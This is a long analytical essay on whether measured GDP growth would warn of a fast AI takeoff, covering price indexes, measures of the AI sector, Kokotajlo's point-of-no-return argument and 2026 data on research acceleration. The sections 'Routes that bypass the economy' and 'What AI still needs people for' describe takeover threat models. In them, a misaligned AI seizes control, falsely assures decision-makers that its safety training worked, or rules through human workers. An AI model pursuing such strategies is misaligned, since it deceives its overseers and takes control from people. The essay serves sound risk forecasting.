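Prices and spending shares change over time, so measured growth depends on which period's prices statisticians use. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, John Wentworth imagines an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, all at $1 each. Then the price of brass falls to 10 cents and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Output has tripled when measured at the old prices, but has risen by only 36% at the new ones.

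Until 1996, the United States valued each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculates how much the choice of base year would have affected US growth in 1998:

| Prices used | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Goods whose prices fall fastest, such as computers, also tend to have the fastest-growing output. Valuing output at older prices gives these goods more weight, which raises measured growth. Measured at 1980 prices, the US economy grew in one later year at almost exactly the pace of a four-year doubling, though nobody regards that year as part of a takeoff.

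US statisticians now use chain-weighting. They calculate growth from each period to the next using only the prices of those two periods, then link the growth rates together. For each step, they take the geometric mean of growth at the old prices and growth at the new ones, known as the Fisher index. In the apples and brass economy, it gives 102%. With chain-weighting, US growth averaged 3.8% a year from 1996 to 1998. Whelan considers this figure more sensible, since nobody would have bought so many computers at the old prices. But under chain-weighting, a good can also become enormously abundant and almost stop affecting growth.

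### A thousandfold increase that barely registers

Imagine that people spend 5% of their money on AI services and 95% on everything else, which grows at 3% a year. AI output doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second, and then grows 8-fold and 16-fold. AI is a poor substitute for food and housing, so whenever AI output doubles relative to everything else, its relative price falls by three-quarters and people spend half as much on it, relative to other goods. With continuously updated spending shares, growth is as follows:

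| Year | Growth in AI output | AI's share of spending at the start | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 5% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 4-fold | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 8-fold | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 16-fold | 0.09% | 3.1% |

AI output is 1,024 times larger after four years, but total output has risen by only 18.5%, compared with 12.6% if everything had grown at 3% a year. Even unlimited AI output would leave the total only about 5% higher than it would have been with 3% growth.

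The arithmetic is the same as for the tasks that AI cannot do, which hold back growth in models such as Jones and Tonetti's. The low growth figure also accurately reflects these consumers' gains from AI, which are small after the first few doublings. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a thousandfold increase in AI work could transform weapons or AI research without making households much richer. Wentworth used to treat the smoothness of economic growth as evidence against a sudden jump in AI, but now thinks it is almost no evidence either way. After such a jump, the total would consist mostly of whatever had stayed expensive, even if that were only paintings by the old masters.

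### New goods can slow growth

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that growth could stay low even if AI could do every task. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) describes an economy that at first makes a single good and grows at 2% a year. A technological advance then automates all production and makes a second good possible. Productivity rises by 30% a year for fourteen years, and people use all the extra capacity to make the second good because they value it more than additional units of the first. By the end, the first good accounts for 1/67 of spending.

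Productivity in making the first good then grows at 100% a year, while productivity in making the second stops growing. Total growth is 100% divided by 67, or 1.5% a year, which is lower than before automation. If nobody had invented the second good, growth would have risen from 2% to 30% and then to 100%, but people would have been much worse off.

The fourteen years of 30% growth would still give plenty of warning, and they contain several four-year doublings. Without the second good, this economy has a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion. Adding that good makes people better off, but the later one-year doubling needed to complete the test never happens.

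New goods could also hide the start of an acceleration. In Trammell's 2026 example, people begin with only food, and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend more of their money on music, so total growth falls from 5% towards 1%. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) shows that a world that never invents string quartets eventually has arbitrarily higher output than one that does, although its people are worse off.

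If the string quartets then disappear, people have as much food as if nobody had invented quartets. But measured output is permanently lower than it would have been, because it grew more slowly while the quartets existed. Whether measured output doubles between two dates can therefore depend on what people produce in between, as well as on what they produce on those dates.

Trammell gives two reasons why new goods could grow more slowly than old ones, although many, such as semiconductors, grow faster. If there are more goods to improve, fewer researchers work on each. And if producers learn mainly by making things, they may improve a new good slowly while it is expensive and they make little of it. In his most extreme model, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet total growth never changes, because by then people have moved their spending to newer goods. He compares this to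 how people spend their money on new books even though they can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like.

### Better data would solve only part of the problem

Economists have long complained that GDP omits valuable things such as free software and home-cooked meals, and that it undercounts the benefit of new products that people would have paid far more to get. Trammell thinks better measurement could in principle fix these faults.

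*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that includes the benefits people get from new and free goods, based on experiments on how much money people would accept to give something up. By this measure, Facebook adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and better smartphones add about 0.63 points, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new measurement for the value of free goods* (2025).

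Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, apply the method to chatbots. They offered American users between $1 and $500 to give up all such tools for a month. From the answers, they estimate that the benefit to users, beyond what they paid, was $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $172 billion a year in March 2026. The companies' worldwide consumer revenue was about $14 billion in 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the benefit at $183 billion by July 2026.

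These sums are large for products that are mostly free, but the increase of $67 billion in a year is only about 0.2% of US output. If free chatbots were the only thing missing from the statistics, including them would hardly bring the world closer to a four-year doubling.

The deeper problem Trammell raises would remain even if statisticians recorded every price and quantity perfectly. If everyone had the same tastes and kept dividing their spending the same way as they grew richer, more output would always mean that people were better off, however the economy got there. But a billionaire spends a smaller share on basic food than someone who is starving, and people made rich by AI might want things that nobody has yet thought of selling.

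How much this matters for AI is uncertain. In 2025, Trammell wrote that he did not consider it "a very strong reason" to expect slow growth after full automation. He thought it much more likely than not that advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10% a year. Jess Riedel replied that the example depends on an unusual pattern of tastes. Past productivity gains did not reveal such a pattern, and Riedel sees little reason to expect that AI will. He expects AGI to bring rapid growth as long as some people want things with no natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

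As of August 2026, Trammell sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or "the human touch", permanently limits growth to at most ten times today's rate. If that doesn't happen and machines do everything, his central estimate is growth millions of times faster than today's, based on how quickly self-replicating robots might multiply. Even in that case, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth peaks at ten times today's rate or less. Overall, he thinks sustained growth is about as likely as not to stay at or below roughly 30% a year. If it does, the world could easily have a four-year doubling but never a one-year doubling.

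### Measuring the AI sector

AI's share of spending is currently rising, unlike in the example where it shrinks to almost nothing. The best estimate of the sector's size comes from *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper that gives its authors' views rather than the Bank's. It estimates how many hours the chips run, based on the electricity that US data centres use for AI, and multiplies those hours by rental prices. This gives $219 billion of spending on AI computing in 2025, up 142% from 2024.

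They then treat the AI sector as an island that trades with the rest of the economy. They add the AI companies' mark-up on the services they sell, count the training of new models as investment, and subtract the electricity and labour that the sector buys. This gives an "AI GDP" of $251 billion in 2025, about the same as the revenue of US passenger airlines. AI GDP grew by 145% during the year.

Adjusted for quality, the growth rate was more than 2,600%. The adjustment is based on the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. For a given amount of text, this price fell by about 97% a year. Models also wrote longer answers, so Korinek and McKelvey reduce the fall to 94%. At that rate, a dollar bought about 16 times as much AI output as a year earlier. They also estimate that developers need about two-thirds less computing each year to train a model to the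 same performance.

Other methods show a much smaller fall in prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) compares two of them for January 2025 to July 2026. Tracking each model's price month to month gives a fall of 7% a year. This misses most of the improvement, because companies tend to release a better model at a similar price instead of cutting the price of the old one. Adjusting for models' test scores gives a fall of about 40% a year. US statisticians use the first kind of method, without a quality adjustment, for software in the consumer price index.

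The table applies each rate of price decline to the same 142% rise in spending:

| Annual fall in AI prices | Growth in AI output |
|---|---|
| 7% | 2.6-fold |
| 40% | 4-fold |
| 94% | 39-fold |

In the simple substitution model, takeoff becomes fast once AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. For the same spending, the first figure would therefore imply a slow takeoff and the other two a fast one. In the model, AI's work is valued by the human work it replaces, and none of these figures quite measures that. An AI model that scores twice as well on a test may not do twice as much useful work. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen at all.

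Adjusting for quality would have a limited effect on total output today, partly because much AI output is used to produce other goods and services. When a law firm uses AI to draft contracts, for example, GDP includes the firm's services to households but doesn't count the AI separately. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if the quality gains had passed fully into final products, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025, which they present as an upper bound. Four extra points of US growth would add about one point to world growth at market exchange rates, or 0.6 points at purchasing power parity. World output would still be growing far too slowly to double in four years.

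The effect could become much larger if AI starts replacing workers throughout the economy. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with wages rather than with last year's AI, and the price might stop falling as fast. Korinek and McKelvey warn that growth in AI's productive capacity, previously invisible in the headline figures, could then appear in them abruptly. Someone relying on those figures would see a fast takeoff, even if the AI sector had been expanding rapidly for years.

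### How the choice of index could decide the test

Consider an economy in which AI makes up 2% of final spending, more than twice its present share in the United States. Over one year, spending on AI rises by 145% and quality-adjusted AI output grows 27-fold, roughly as Korinek and McKelvey estimate for 2025. Everything else grows by 3% at constant prices. Even if statisticians agree on all these figures, they can report very different growth rates:

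| Method | Growth in total output |
|---|---|
| Prices at the start of the year | 55% |
| Prices at the end of the year | 8% |
| Fisher index, updated once a year | 29% |
| Fisher index, updated every quarter | 15% |

If growth continued at these rates, two of the four methods would show a four-year doubling. Whether the Fisher index shows one depends only on how often statisticians update it. The frequency usually makes little difference because prices change slowly, but it could decide the result when AI prices fall by 91% in a year.

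The quality adjustment matters at least as much. If AI prices fell by 40%, as in Zhu's main estimate, all four methods would give growth of 7% to 9%. Two observers who adjusted for quality differently could therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether the economy was on course for a four-year doubling or only in a strong boom.

Christiano also expected output measures to disagree about whether a takeoff was fast or slow. His reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast* suggests two ways of valuing AI research. A natural one is to value human mental work equally in every field. The one most favourable to his prediction is to value everything on Earth as alien accountants would if they knew its eventual worth. They would credit early AI research with the enormous output it later made possible, so measured output would start rising sooner. He considered a fast takeoff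 fairly unlikely on that measure, but it could not provide a warning because people at the time would not know what the research would eventually be worth.

Measuring output at today's prices would keep AI's weight from shrinking, but Trammell objects that this measure would also respond to changes that hardly matter. If someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that ran on it, output at today's prices could soar without the world seeming very different. The 18.8% growth at 1980 prices was a similar false alarm.

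There is also no ready replacement for measured output. Trammell and Jones propose inferring living standards from interest rates and from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Their main estimate is that Americans' lifetime well-being has risen more than fivefold since 1940. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, well-being has fallen by more than half.

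Governments could still use economic figures to trigger policies. Trammell suggests agreeing on some responses in advance, such as a basic income that begins to grow once capital's share of income passes 80%. To use the four-year criterion as a trigger, governments would have to agree before the acceleration began on how to adjust AI prices for quality, which index to use and how often to update it. If they waited until growth was abnormal, opponents of the response could choose a method that showed no doubling.

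## How the ability to intervene could end before growth accelerates

Output statistics record what people have already done with AI, so even perfect figures would lag behind what AI can do. This lag matters more if AI can become dangerous before the products, factories and customers needed for growth are in place. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this could happen, and that people could lose most of their ability to reduce the risk years before growth accelerates. A definition that guaranteed a long boom would then be of little help, because the boom would start after most of that ability was gone.

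### Two delays

Kokotajlo treats faster growth as an effect of AI progress, and thinks other possible causes, such as fusion power and space mining, are unlikely to speed up the world economy within about twenty years. Once AI is useful enough to raise growth, there is a lag before growth rises, while companies build products and customers adopt them. A point of no return also comes some time after AI becomes dangerous enough to cause it. The useful and dangerous abilities may be different, and so may the delays.

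Let U be the date when AI becomes useful enough to raise growth and L the deployment lag. Let D be the date when dangerous AI exists and R the delay before the point of no return. The point of no return comes before the acceleration if

D + R < U + L, or equivalently D − U < L − R.

Dangerous AI can therefore arrive after useful AI and still cause a point of no return before growth accelerates, as long as it arrives later by less than the difference between the two delays. In each row of this table, useful AI exists in 2030 and dangerous AI in 2033:

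| Deployment lag | Delay before the point of no return | Growth accelerates | Point of no return | Time to act after growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |
| 5 years | 1 year | 2035 | 2034 | None |
| 5 years | 5 years | 2035 | 2038 | 3 years |

In the five-year, one-year case, the takeoff could still meet the strict four-year criterion, but people would have lost their influence a year before the boom began. Even in the top row, anyone who waited for annual world figures would have 12 to 18 months rather than two years.

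Kokotajlo says variance and uncertainty favor his view. They do support his claim that growth is a poor proxy for the point of no return, since two events with separate causes and delays could easily happen years apart. But we can't infer from uncertainty alone which would happen first, and he accepts that growth could accelerate years before the point of no return.

In a later review of his own post, he went further and wrote that the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates, and that most AI risk lies in worlds where it does. The claim about risk could be right even if growth usually accelerates first. Suppose the economy gives no warning in 40% of takeoffs, and half of those end in catastrophe. If only 15% of the other takeoffs end in catastrophe, because people use the warning well, the takeoffs without warning account for about 70% of catastrophes.

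People could have other warnings of AI takeoff even without an economic one. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, several years before anyone builds an AI able to cause a point of no return, companies invent technologies that could boost growth, but these take even longer to spread around the world. Profitable weaker systems, rapid research progress and smaller accidents have already alarmed people by the time the dangerous AI exists. Growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. This takeoff would be fast by Christiano's criterion, even though people had years of evidence that something was coming.

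### Routes that bypass the economy

Kokotajlo's case for a short delay between dangerous AI and the point of no return rests on a list of scenarios. In the most direct scenario, an AI takes political or military control of the important parts of the world. He argues that this might be quicker than transforming the economy, partly because the necessary skills might be easier to develop. Wars can also be short. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, whereas speeding up the whole economy might require people to design new products, test them and build factories to make them.

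Cost is another reason. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and an AI that costs $1 million a day to run could be worth the money as the hidden strategist of a political faction. It would be useless for ordinary work. At $365 million a year, it would have to become about 7,300 times cheaper to compete with an office worker who costs $50,000. If prices fell by 94% a year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate for AI of constant quality, that would take a little over three years. At the 40% a year in Zhu's main estimate, it would take about seventeen. (An AI that good might do the work of many people, which would shorten both figures.)

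An AI with harmful goals might win without taking control, by neutralising the people who would oppose it, since delay would then work in its favour. Kokotajlo described those people in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. The AI would only have to help convince those in power that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, which many respected people would already be saying. This looks harder now in one respect, because heads of AI companies argue in public for slowing down. But the AI could still succeed against a larger group of critics if decision-makers believed a false assurance for long enough.

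People could also cause the point of no return, using AI with no goals of its own. A company or government that dismisses the risk might use its latest systems to win the argument about it. AI persuasion tools might make public debate so much worse that societies could no longer agree on what to do about safety. Someone using AI might cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. Dozens seems high, given that nine countries have nuclear weapons, but he is right that destroying an economy can be far easier than speeding one up.

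Hoarding would directly weaken the link between AI capability and economic output. In a new cold war, the great powers might keep their best AI research to themselves, so growth would stay normal even though the technology to raise it existed. National accounts usually value government services at what they cost to provide, so a secret military system would appear in GDP as spending on staff and equipment, however powerful it was.

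The scenario closest to current events is rapid research automation, which Kokotajlo calls a "sonic boom". AI speeds up the development of better AI, so new generations arrive faster than the economy can absorb the old ones. If each generation takes two years to affect output and a new one appears every six months, researchers will have built four more by the time the first does, or eight if research doubles in speed. One of these might be dangerous and need very little time to cause a point of no return.

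Kokotajlo argues that having so many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. That is true, but one could also list many ways for AI to make large amounts of money before it becomes dangerous. His more useful argument is that growth is a weak warning whether or not AI's skills arrive together. If they do, AI quickly goes from being able to do nothing important to being able to do everything, and growth accelerates only after the point of no return. If they arrive separately, the economically useful skills could come before or after the dangerous ones.

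### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism to show that power can shift before growth accelerates. By 1700, European states directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The usual starting date for the industrial revolution is 1760, and he puts the real rise in world growth at around 1850. Many of the people whom Europeans came to dominate had passed the point of no return long before then.

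Christiano once compared a slow takeoff to the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

Christiano disputed the history in the comments, arguing that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. He used population figures, which are a reasonable guide to output in an age when extra production mostly fed extra people:

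| Period | Population growth per year, Britain | Population growth per year, world |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

World population growth had doubled before 1700, and British growth had nearly tripled. Kokotajlo answered that people at the time would not have recognised the change until about 1700, because growth had fluctuated before, such as during recoveries from disasters. By then it was too late to stop European domination. However, he accepted that the case was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

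Their exchange included a modern version of the history, in which American output doubles in 15 years, then again in seven, and observers agree that growth has changed only at the end of the seven years. This version gives more warning than the original did, because a seven-year doubling means growth of about 10% a year. Quarterly American figures would soon show that, even if people watching only world output missed it.

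The analogy has other weaknesses. Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies and was helped by a smallpox epidemic. The Aztecs also had no say in how Spain developed its ships and guns, whereas governments today can inspect and regulate AI companies before they build anything dangerous. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison. The conquest shows that a group can gain lasting power over others while world output is still growing slowly, but it gives little evidence of how likely this is with AI.

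### Regulation could hold back growth alone

Kokotajlo later added Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that laws and bureaucracy might stop AI from transforming the economy until it is powerful enough to get around them. This would lengthen the deployment lag without delaying dangerous AI.

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky points out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but that getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. He makes the same argument about houses, which planning laws often forbid people to build, and about aircraft and medical equipment, where he thinks most of the cost comes from regulation. If governments cared so much about doubling output, he says, they could already open their borders and allow more building. He imagines a company whose technology could produce a true self-driving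 car, but the same technology ends the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

He also expects the most dangerous system to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale. Its makers might see obvious commercial uses for it but have no time to pursue them.

Christiano replied that AI could help make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He expected some places to refuse to build them, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky answered that rich countries often make the same regulatory mistakes without coordinating, and gave their immigration restrictions as an example.

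How much the barriers matter depends on how much of the economy they cover. Suppose AI raises growth to 20% a year in lightly regulated industries while everything else grows at 3%. If those industries make up a tenth of world output, total growth is 4.7%, which could be mistaken for ordinary growth in a good year. If they make up a fifth, it is 6.4%, above the 5% that Davidson treats as a sign of takeoff. One country with a large economy might produce a visible signal if it were willing to keep its barriers low, so Yudkowsky's argument requires the barriers to be strict and nearly universal.

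The barriers might still leave room to respond through AI-assisted safety research. The short post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* observes that the forces keeping AI out of housing would probably not keep it out of AI safety research. If so, people could work with strong AI tools for years while output looked ordinary.

### Davidson's estimates of the gap

In 2023, Tom Davidson put numbers on parts of the argument in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He measured capability takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could do it profitably with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. If AI reached human level by 2100, he gave these probabilities:

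| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% |
| Under 1 year | 25% |
| Under 3 years | 50% |
| Under 10 years | 80% |

His median was therefore about three years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after that, unless people chose to go slower, because companies could put enormous amounts of AI labour into research.

Actual use would take longer. If developers made AI safe, he expected about ten years to pass between AI doing 20% of economic tasks and AI doing more than 95%. New technologies typically take decades to affect growth noticeably. Workers and organisations that stand to lose would resist, and people would be cautious about handing over important decisions, even to systems they had strong evidence to trust. He expected much less delay inside AI research, where companies can deploy their own systems with few outside barriers.

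He also suggested that deployment could fall further behind because a company might use its best AI to build a better one instead of selling it, and put off selling until it had something superhuman. The economic impact could then be extremely sudden. If the AI had harmful goals, its effects might not follow human deployment decisions at all, because it could override those decisions once it was able to.

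Even so, a three-year rise in capability and a ten-year rise in use don't imply that growth would look normal when AI reached human level. Suppose companies used AI for 20% of cognitive tasks as soon as it could do them, and that share then rose evenly to 95% over ten years. After three years, when AI could do every cognitive task, it would be doing a little over 40% of them. If the rollout started three years later, AI would be doing 20% at that point, which Davidson values at about $10 trillion a year. In either case, the economy would already have changed a great deal. For danger to come before that change, the rollout would have to start even later, or AI would have to become dangerous well before it could do every cognitive task.

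Davidson gave a 15% probability that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity, an estimate he considered especially fragile. He didn't go higher mainly because $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected that AI would need to be able to do more than 60%, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower people. He also expected developers to train AI for valuable work and not for taking over the world, apart from possible military uses, and companies to reorganise their work to benefit from it. Finally, he thought human-level AI was unlikely before 2030, which left time for AI's economic contribution to grow.

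Davidson's probability that the danger arrives before growth visibly accelerates could be higher than the 15%. AI's contribution could pass $3 trillion a year, and even his $5 trillion marker, while total growth still looked fairly normal. The 15% excludes such cases, although someone watching annual growth would have little reason to think a takeoff had begun.

### Why growth might still come first

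Christiano remained unconvinced by Kokotajlo's argument. He thinks AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies will be able to deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. In the formula, L would then be small.

In his reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, he also said it was "extremely easy to imagine" AI adding trillions of dollars of value, rather than billions, well before it became superintelligent. He argued that one could list enough applications to reach that total, and that continuing the growth rates of the time for another five to ten years would give a similar figure. He suspected that people who found this hard to picture were expecting transformative AI in the 2020s, while he thought the 2030s were most likely. If transformative AI arrives sooner, his argument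 is weaker, because AI's revenue has fewer years to grow.

Companies have strong reasons to sell what they build. Davidson expected even those that gave priority to research to do some easy, profitable deployment, if only to attract investment, and others to specialise in serving the wider economy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes AI companies as racing for market share and investors' money, and reports that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (The figures leave out Google's Gemini.)

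If the US AI sector kept growing at 145% a year, the rate Korinek and McKelvey estimate for 2025, it would pass $3 trillion a year in 2028. The trillions of dollars Christiano refers to may therefore be quite close, but forecasters now expect powerful AI sooner too.

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky that the world would see a year of 10% growth before any catastrophe. He called this very likely, but acknowledged that it "might be too late to be helpful".

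### Capability and output in 2026

World output is still growing at an ordinary rate, but AI has improved very fast. This year AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Such results barely affect GDP because proofs aren't sold. They are still relevant to danger because the same training methods also improve coding and AI research.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with easily checked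 answers.

The gap between these test results and economic output supports Kokotajlo only if AI can do a great deal of valuable work that companies have not yet given it. The tests may instead exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work, in which case it has less unused capability.

There is good evidence that time horizons somewhat exaggerate what models can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with internal data from AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Real research is messier than a test, so part of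 the gap may arise because models lack skills that most jobs need.

But AI could be poor at most jobs and still speed up its own development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October to find out how much difference this makes. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

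METR estimates that Anthropic's model improvement has sped up about twofold, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

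This is the early part of Kokotajlo's research-automation scenario, when AI is speeding up AI research but world growth is still normal. It supports Davidson's expectation that deployment would be quicker in AI research than elsewhere. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's findings. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, now expects that unless companies deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. If they are right, AI could take over AI research about a year before the AI sector's contribution reached $3 trillion. Davidson's reassurance that human-level AI was unlikely before 2030 also looks weaker than it did in 2023.

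Forecasters disagree sharply about the separate question of whether faster research would soon transform society. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" with strong records on other subjects estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms.

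| Median probability | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outdoes human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme social events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of Covid and a doubling of world energy use within a year. The groups nearly agreed on what AI success in long research projects would mean for AI progress, but they still disagreed about the social effects even when assuming a threefold acceleration. The specialists generally took such an acceleration to mean human-level AI, followed by enormous changes in energy use. The superforecasters pointed to physical and technical barriers and to human intervention. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly AI capability changes the world outside the laboratory,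 and both of Kokotajlo's delays depend on this. The study had only 18 participants, and its AI specialists were not representative of the field, so it is weaker evidence about which group is right than about where they disagree.

Companies are also holding back some of what they can build. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The motive is very different from a government's when it hoards weapons, but the effect on output is similar, because customers can't use the withheld models. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. If a release pause lasts much longer than that, the model could speed up AI research for months before it contributes anything to the wider economy.

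In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, to improve security and alignment (making sure the model has the intended goals). Delaying training postpones useful and dangerous abilities together, so unlike a pause on release, it doesn't widen the gap between what AI can do and what it contributes to output. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

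So capability is already running ahead of output, at least in mathematics, software and AI research. Kokotajlo's argument requires this gap, but the gap doesn't show that a point of no return has passed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, although it thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A point of no return could be hard to recognise at the time, so no such review can rule one out completely. But Anthropic was still able to postpone its next training run and withhold new models from the market, and governments could still require its competitors to do the same.

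## How the ability to intervene could change during visible fast growth

If growth accelerates before the point of no return, people enter the boom with some power to intervene, but they may lose it before the first one-year doubling is complete. At the start, AI would still need people to run its power stations, chip factories and mines. But much of the boom would consist of building machines that can do those jobs, and firms and governments would come to rely on the income. A year of warning early in the boom could therefore be more useful than a year near its end.

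### What AI still needs people for

Cotra proposes a milestone called self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself if every human died. It would have to repair its own power supply, mine quartz, make chips from it and build data centres, then find new materials as the old ones ran short. She thinks such a population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

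In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree mainly about how quickly software progress carries over to the physical world. Lee gives AI less than a 10% chance of no longer needing humans within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He saw delivery robots working well on a university campus six years earlier, and they still aren't everywhere. He also argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, restarting the factories might take decades because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those tasks because automating them is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

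If Lee is right, AI would depend on human workers throughout any takeoff in the next two decades. But this dependence gives people leverage only if they can agree to withhold their work. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society a decade or more before robots could replace human workers, by having people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, though he hopes they would refuse. Cotra also thinks AI could hold power while still needing human labour, as human rulers always have. The need for workers therefore protects people better against extinction than against loss of control, since an AI that killed everyone too early would shut itself down.

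### How fast factories could multiply

Physical production also takes time to expand. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates how much time in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, and assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same. Growth then depends on how quickly factories, machines and power stations can produce more of themselves.

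Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the constraints one at a time. These figures are for factories that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance:

| Constraints included | Doubling time of physical output |
|---|---|
| None: robot labour is free and all output is reinvested | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing have a cost | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel extraction also need twice as much equipment | 1.0 years |
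| New equipment also takes a month to become useful, and new buildings six months | 1.2 years |
| People also consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

If the factories never stopped, the last figure would be 1.2 years. Binder notes that a doubling time of about a year agrees with other estimates that assume full automation, including a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar.

Even a fully automated world economy would probably need better production technology than today's to double in one year, unless people consumed very little. Binder expects AI to supply that technology within a few doublings, so the need for it would delay a one-year doubling but not rule it out. He measures physical production, which could double while total output grew more slowly, because total output includes services that people still want from other people.

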